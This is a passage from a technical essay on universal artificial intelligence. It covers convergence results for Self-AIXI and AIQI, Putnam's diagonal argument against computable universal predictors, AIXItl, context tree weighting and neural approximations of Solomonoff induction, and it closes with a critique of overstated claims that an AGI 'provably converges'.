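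### Self-AIXI with exploration

Kim and Lee apply the same method to Self-AIXI. With probability $1-\tau$, their version takes the action with the highest $Q^\zeta_\xi$, and otherwise it takes a random action. If the true environment is in the environment class and this modified agent is in the policy class, the two mixtures together predict the agent's whole future correctly in the limit. The exploration argument then implies that the agent's value estimates become accurate for every plan of a fixed length.

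They prove this part in full and say that the rest of the AIQI proof carries over "almost verbatim", without writing out the final theorem. The remaining steps seem to pose no obstacle. Self-AIXI's value estimates involve no rounding and no waiting for returns, so the chain can be as long as we like, and the only remaining loss comes from exploration. By the same calculation as before, this loss is at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.02 for $\tau=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

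This repairs the result by changing the agent. The original Self-AIXI doesn't explore at random, and the claim that it converges to AIXI still depends on the off-policy condition. The new result also bounds the gap to the best possible value in the true environment, while the 2023 theorem was about value under the mixture.

### Small experiments

Both papers test computable approximations based on context tree weighting, which efficiently averages over many models that predict the next bit from a limited number of previous bits. Catt and colleagues report that their approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and did equally well in two.

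Kim and Lee compare AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI from 2011 that samples possible futures instead of planning exactly. The three tasks are rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it, simplified poker with three cards, and finding a goal on a 4 × 4 grid. They ran each experiment with 8 random seeds, for 100,000 steps with AIQI and 10,000 with MC-AIXI-CTW, and plotted average reward against computing time. AIQI did better for the same computing time on all three tasks because it chooses an action without simulating the future. Kim and Lee add that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

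The settings in these runs are far from those in the theorem. AIQI at first explored almost all the time, then reduced this to a minimum of 1%. It used horizons of 4, 2 and 12 steps with a period equal to the horizon, which leaves no room for the lookahead used in the proof. It distinguished only 9 levels of return in two tasks and 13 in the third. With 9 levels, the theorem's formula requires a tolerance above 1, which every policy meets because values lie between 0 and 1.

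## Whether a system that can be built inherits any guarantee

The theorems about AIQI and the exploring version of Self-AIXI rely on a reflective oracle, which no computer can run. The programs in the experiments were different algorithms with related designs. A program inherits a convergence theorem only if the proof works for it. No proof of the broadest guarantees can work for any program, by an argument Putnam published in 1963.

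### The sequence that defeats a predictor

Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, but no predictor meets both requirements.

Take any computable predictor $p$. Run it on the empty string and write down whichever bit it considers no more likely than the other. Run it again on the string so far, write down the less likely bit again, and continue forever. A program can carry out every step, so the resulting sequence is computable. But $p$ never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so its forecasts don't converge, and it loses at least one bit of log loss at every step. (If a program can only approximate the forecasts, it may be unable to tell whether one is exactly 1/2. An estimate to within 0.01 still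 lets it pick a bit with probability at most 0.51, which is enough.)

Laplace's rule, for example, estimates the chance that the next bit is 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. We write whichever bit the rule gives the lower probability, or 0 if they tie. The first forecast is 1/2, so we write 0. The next is 1/3, so we write 1. The forecasts continue 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and the sequence is 010101… This alternating pattern is easy to predict, but Laplace's rule never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2.

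We could add alternation to the predictor's hypotheses, but the improved predictor would have a different sequence of this kind. The program for that sequence is the predictor plus a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Anyone with a copy of the predictor and enough computing time can generate the sequence.

The argument also applies to agents. Lattimore and Hutter's environment, which withholds reward from a deterministic program, can be adapted to a randomized one. With two actions, the environment estimates the program's action probabilities to within 0.01 and gives a reward of 1 only for the action with the lower estimate. The best policy gets 1 at every step, while the agent's expected reward is at most 0.51, so the gap is always at least 0.49. So no computable policy is strongly or weakly asymptotically optimal, or asymptotically optimal in mean,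 in the class of all computable environments.

A smaller class can avoid this problem because it may not contain the environment that runs the agent's program. Cohen and colleagues remark that Inq's way of exploring is tractable for manageable classes, but Inq's theorem then assumes that the smaller class contains the true environment.

Sterkenburg calls a predictor universally reliable if its forecasts converge for every computable source, and universally optimal if it does about as well as any method we could use. $M$ is reliable, but we can't use it. If the methods we could use are the computable ones, none of them is optimal, because for each one, another computable method does better by an unlimited margin on some sequence.

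### Degrees of uncomputability

For some uncomputable quantities, a program that runs forever can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value. Such quantities are called limit-computable. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes Kolmogorov complexity as incomputable but limit-computable. We can estimate $K(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and keeping the length of the shortest one that has printed $x$ and halted. The estimate can fall only finitely many times, so it eventually reaches the right value. But a shorter program might still be running, so in general we can't tell whether the estimate is final.

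A program can likewise approximate $M(x)$ from below, and $M$ dominates every other semimeasure that a program can approximate this way. Sterkenburg argues that this dominance does not make $M$ optimal by a relaxed standard, because we predict with the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, which no program can approximate from below.

Sterkenburg's proof assumes, for contradiction, that a program could compute $M$'s predictions. One could then use this program to build a sequence by writing 1s until $M$'s probability for another 1 exceeds 1/2, writing a 0, and repeating these two steps forever. Each run of 1s must end, because $M$ learns to predict an endless run of 1s. The resulting sequence is computable, but it has infinitely many 0s at points where $M$ gives a 1 a probability above 1/2. This contradicts the convergence of $M$ on computable sequences. Sterkenburg credits the result to Leike and Hutter,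 who first proved it in 2015 by a longer argument.

The forecasts of $M$ are therefore only limit-computable. AIXI is even harder to approximate. Meulemans and colleagues note that a program can approximate the mixture $\xi$ from below but not the agent, and Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI isn't even limit-computable. This is because no estimate can confirm that two actions are equally good, so the choice between them may never settle. An agent that switches actions only when the estimated advantage exceeds some fixed $\varepsilon$ does settle, with a small loss in value.

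| Quantity | What an endless computation can do |
|---|---|
| The probability $M(x)$ of a string | approach it from below |
| The forecast $M(1\mid x)$ | approach it, with estimates that may rise and fall |
| An action within $\varepsilon$ of the best under $\xi$ | settle on one eventually |
| AIXI's exact action | not always settle |

Sterkenburg shows that we cannot find a best predictor by also counting limit-computable predictors as methods, because Putnam's argument applies again at every such level of computability. To issue a forecast, we must also decide when to stop improving the estimate. If a program makes this decision, the whole procedure is computable and loses its universal reliability, and if no program can make it, we cannot obtain the forecast.

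Sterkenburg argues that if we give up on computability and value $M$ only for its reliability, a mixture over the computable measures would do just as well, and its probabilities would sum to one, whereas those of $M$ sum to less.

### Powerful predictors are complicated

Legg showed in *Machine Super Intelligence* that the diagonal sequence limits how simple a good computable predictor can be. Say that a predictor has power $n$ if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses on every computable sequence of complexity up to $n$. A predictor $p$ makes infinitely many on its own diagonal sequence (counting ties as wrong), whose complexity is at most $K(p)$ plus a constant $c$. A predictor of power $n$ must therefore satisfy

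$$K(p)>n-c.$$

Predictors with complexity close to this limit exist. To follow all programs of up to $n$ bits, a predictor needs the number of outputs to wait for at each step. It can compute this from the number of programs that eventually stall, which takes about $n$ bits to store.

Legg then proves that we can't always recognize such a predictor. Given a formal system that proves only true statements, we can write a program that lists its theorems until it finds one of the form "predictor $p$ has power $n$", and then prints $p$. This program needs a fixed number of bits plus about $2\log_2n$ to specify $n$. If $n$ is large enough, the program's length is less than $n-c$, so it would print a predictor too complex for a program of that length. The search therefore never succeeds. For example, if the fixed number of bits and $c$ add up to 10,000, the system can't prove that any specific predictor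 has power 10,030, although such predictors exist.

This theorem is weaker than it may sound because it depends on including sequences that take arbitrarily long to compute. A short program is enough if we only want to predict sequences that some program of up to $n$ bits can compute, taking at most $t^2$ steps for the $t$-th bit. To predict that bit, the short program runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $t^2$ steps and follows the majority of those that have been right so far. As with time-limited classifiers, it provably makes at most $n$ wrong guesses, whatever the value of $n$. But for $n=100$ it would have to run about $2.5\times10^{30}$ programs.

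### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl applies a similar search to agents. It limits programs to length $l$ and to computation time $t$ per action. Each program recommends actions and estimates the value it will achieve under the mixture. Before acting, AIXItl searches all formal proofs up to a given length, and it accepts a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overestimates this value. At every step it runs all the accepted programs and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate.

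Hutter proved in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXItl's reward estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that stays within the limits and has a short enough proof of its estimate's validity. The proof requirement prevents a program from being selected because it overestimates its reward. It also excludes good programs whose estimates are accurate but hard to prove valid.

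AIXItl takes on the order of $2^l\cdot t$ steps per action, and its initial search takes time exponential in the length of the proofs. With $l=100$ bits, the length of only about a dozen characters of text, it may have to run about $10^{30}$ programs per action.

The theorem compares provable estimates of value under the mixture. It does not imply that AIXItl's value approaches the best possible value in any particular environment. AIXItl also depends on the prior, as AIXI does, and because it is computable, it can't be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

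### Context trees

MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent by Joel Veness and colleagues that Kim and Lee compared with AIQI, replaces the universal mixture with one that a computer can calculate exactly. Each hypothesis is a tree that uses the most recent bits, up to a fixed depth, to assign a probability to the next bit. With a maximum depth of 5, there are 458,330 such trees. Context tree weighting averages over all of them, and over the unknown probabilities at their leaves, by updating only six nodes per bit.

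For prediction there is a regret bound on every sequence. For a tree with $k$ leaves, the excess loss after $n$ bits is at most

$$2k-1+k\Big(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac nk+1\Big)$$

bits, provided that $n\ge k$. With four leaves and a million bits, this is about 47 bits. The bound grows slowly with $n$, unlike the one for $M$, because the method has to estimate each leaf's probability with increasing precision.

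The bound covers far fewer patterns than Solomonoff's. Suppose the bits are 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 elsewhere. A very short program generates this sequence, so $M$ makes only a limited number of wrong guesses. A tree of depth 30 uses only the previous 30 bits to predict the next one. Once the gaps between 1s are longer than that, those bits are all 0s before every 1, so they don't show when the next 1 is due. Context tree weighting therefore fails to predict nearly all of the thousand 1s in the first million bits, and its errors grow without limit as the sequence continues.

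The regret bound also doesn't guarantee that the agent acts well. It holds for whatever actions the agent takes, but like every on-policy result, it doesn't establish what untried actions would have done. Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies requires ergodic environments, exact planning and a growing horizon, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW looks a fixed number of steps ahead and estimates the best plan by sampling. More samples bring the plan closer to the best one under the tree mixture, but even that best plan may be bad in the actual environment.

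### Networks trained on the output of programs

Neural networks can approximate a richer mixture. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on data generated by universal machines so that they would learn to make Solomonoff-style forecasts without explicitly running programs.

Suppose we draw random programs, run each for a limited time, and train a network to predict their outputs by minimizing log loss. The network's expected loss equals that of the ideal mixture for this training distribution plus a nonnegative term that is zero only if their forecasts agree. So the mixture's forecasts minimize the expected loss. If training reached this minimum exactly, the network would inherit the mixture's regret bound for programs within the time limit.

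Actual training has not been proved to reach the minimum. Many hypotheses also never appear in the data. If a 40-bit program has a weight of $2^{-40}$, we expect to draw it about once in $10^{12}$ samples. However well the finished network has learned, it is still a computable predictor, so it has a diagonal sequence.

Later work applies the idea to language models, most directly *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that training a large predictor on internet-scale data can count as approximating universal compression, more closely as it scales. They suggest that adding planning to such a predictor could produce a general agent, but call the supporting arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

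Sterkenburg objects that calling a system an "approximation" of Solomonoff induction conveys very little information. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a set of limits under which that predictor is the only program that runs, so every such predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine. The description would be informative only if one fixed the machine and showed how close the approximation is.

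He also cites Neth's dilemma. Defenders of universal induction reply that priors built on different machines eventually agree, but this covers only the exact predictors. Two computable approximations may not converge to each other, even on data from a computable source, so defenders can't combine this reply with the advice to use approximations.

I think this objection is right about guarantees, but it does not show that a network preferring simple patterns will predict badly. Sterkenburg finds it interesting that some networks favor functions that an ordinary compression algorithm can shorten. He treats this as a particular bias that suits only some data, and that we have to study as such.

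### Universal prediction in polynomial time

Limiting the running time of the hypotheses preserves dominance. The informal post *Proof idea* states that, as a consequence, if some program of $C$ bits predicts the data well within given limits on time and memory, the mixture over all programs within those limits loses at most about $C$ bits more than that program. But summing over the programs directly takes time exponential in $C$.

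*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) proves that a much faster method exists if a fast randomized program can produce an estimate between $K(x)$ and $K^t(x)$, up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the length of $x$. Here $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps.

The data may come from any randomized program of $s$ bits that runs for at most $t$ steps. The predictor is given $s$ and $t$ and forecasts symbols of $n$ bits each. A forecast counts as accurate if no event has a predicted probability more than $\varepsilon$ away from the true one. If the sequence is long enough, the forecast at a randomly chosen position is accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the running time is polynomial in $t$. The required length is of order $s\,n^2\varepsilon^{-6}\delta^{-5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.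 A second version needs only about $s\,\varepsilon^{-2}\delta^{-1}$ symbols. For $s=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this is a million symbols times an unknown constant. However, the second version must be given the length of the sequence in advance, and its running time is exponential in $1/\delta$.

The proof has the same outline as the one for Solomonoff's theorem. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains the extra step that makes the algorithm fast. A known procedure can sample continuations of a string from a time-limited universal distribution, but its running time is exponential in the string's "computational depth", which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the string if the description must also run quickly. For the whole past of a sequence, the depth can be about $s$.

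Hirahara and Nanashima therefore cut the sequence into blocks. The predictor gives the universal machine all earlier blocks as input that programs may read, and conditions only on the beginning of the current block. Under the assumption, the depths of the blocks, each given the earlier ones, add up to little more than the depth of the whole sequence. So most blocks have depth of order $\log t$, and time exponential in this depth is polynomial in $t$.

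But the assumption is probably false, because it would break modern cryptography. A stream cipher expands a short secret key into a long sequence that no fast program should be able to tell from coin flips. If the cipher and its key take 5,000 bits to describe, the sequence has a short, fast program, and $M$ makes at most about 5,000 wrong guesses on it. A fast universal predictor would also learn to predict the sequence, which would break the cipher. Goldberg and colleagues note that the assumption rules out even a weak kind of one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), the sampling step in an earlier theorem by Hirahara and Nanashima is also provably infeasible under cryptographic assumptions.

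Hirahara and Nanashima also construct a family of polynomial-time predictors and prove, without any assumption, that if any polynomial-time program can predict the next bits of a source to constant accuracy, some member of the family can too. This result comes close to the optimality that Sterkenburg finds missing. It is consistent with Putnam's argument because no single member is optimal. Each has a limited running time, and predicting its diagonal sequence takes a member with a higher limit. The user still has to know how much time the pattern requires.

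These theorems concern prediction, so they do not address the exploration problem. Goldberg and colleagues add that the guarantees they survey are much stronger than anything machine learning achieves in practice, because the guarantees must hold for every efficient source, not just the structured data people usually care about.

### What a computer has checked

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. It could be useful in this field, where a standard textbook contained a false convergence theorem for years and Wyeth had to withdraw a more recent proof.

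Formal verification so far covers the foundations. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) reports using the proof assistant HOL4 with Michael Norrish to verify basic facts about Kolmogorov complexity. These include the theorem that changing the universal machine changes complexity by at most a constant, the uncomputability of complexity, and the Kraft inequality, which bounds the total weight of the programs by 1.

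*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) comes with a partial formalization in another proof assistant, Lean 4. One of the checked results concerns an approximation that changes its answer at most once, although no program can compute a bound on when it will change. The standard example is to answer "this program never halts" until the program halts. None of the checked results is a convergence theorem for AIXI. There seems to be no machine-checked proof of Solomonoff's theorem either, although the proof by dominance is short.

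### "Our AGI uses universal induction, so it provably converges"

Suppose a company makes this claim about a system in which a large trained network predicts observations and rewards, and a planner searches for the action with the highest predicted reward.

The word "uses" is already a problem, because the network is computable and $M$ is not, so Solomonoff's theorem does not apply to the network. To say instead that the network approximates $M$, the company would need a theorem about the approximation, with a stated machine and a bound on the error. Such a theorem would probably show that the error in the forecasts converges, but people who hear that an AGI "converges" are likely to think of a different quantity, how well it acts.

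The company would also have to name a class of environments, which can't be all computable environments for any form of asymptotic optimality. It would then need a reason to believe that the real world belongs to the smaller class it named. Such a reason is hard to give for a system that interacts with people and with other AI systems, some of which may be copies of itself.

The guarantee also depends on which history the system converges along. If the planner only takes the actions that look best, the theorem covers at most the consequences of those actions. If the system also explores, it may cause irreversible damage and still satisfy the theorem, because the comparison starts from the damaged situation. The claim specifies neither a mode of convergence nor a time by which the errors will be small, so no failure during the system's use would contradict it.

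Catt's thesis makes the more modest claim that continued improvement of AIXI's approximations will eventually lead to practical artificial general intelligence. This forecast about research may turn out to be true, but none of the convergence theorems implies it.

The wording in *From AGI to ASI* is more careful than the company's, though not throughout. Genewein and colleagues first describe AIXI as optimal for the class of all computable environments, which a reader could take to mean optimal in each of them. They then specify that AIXI maximizes expected reward averaged over these environments with the universal weights, and that it does not get the highest reward in every one. This is true by AIXI's definition, so it holds even for an AIXI whose dogmatic prior makes it repeat a poor action forever.

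They also write that AIXI solves the problem of exploration implicitly and stops exploring once it is certain enough. This is right for the weighted average over environments, but in a particular environment, stopping can leave AIXI permanently short of the best possible value. They say that the choice of universal machine, which many people consider irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice, but for an agent it can matter in the limit too.

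The company could defend a much narrower claim. It might list a thousand environments, build an agent that follows Inq's exploration rule for that list to within a small error, and state that if the real environment is on the list, the agent's value will eventually come close to the best value still available to it. Most of the argument about the system's safety would then have to be about whether the real environment is on the list, which is an empirical question.
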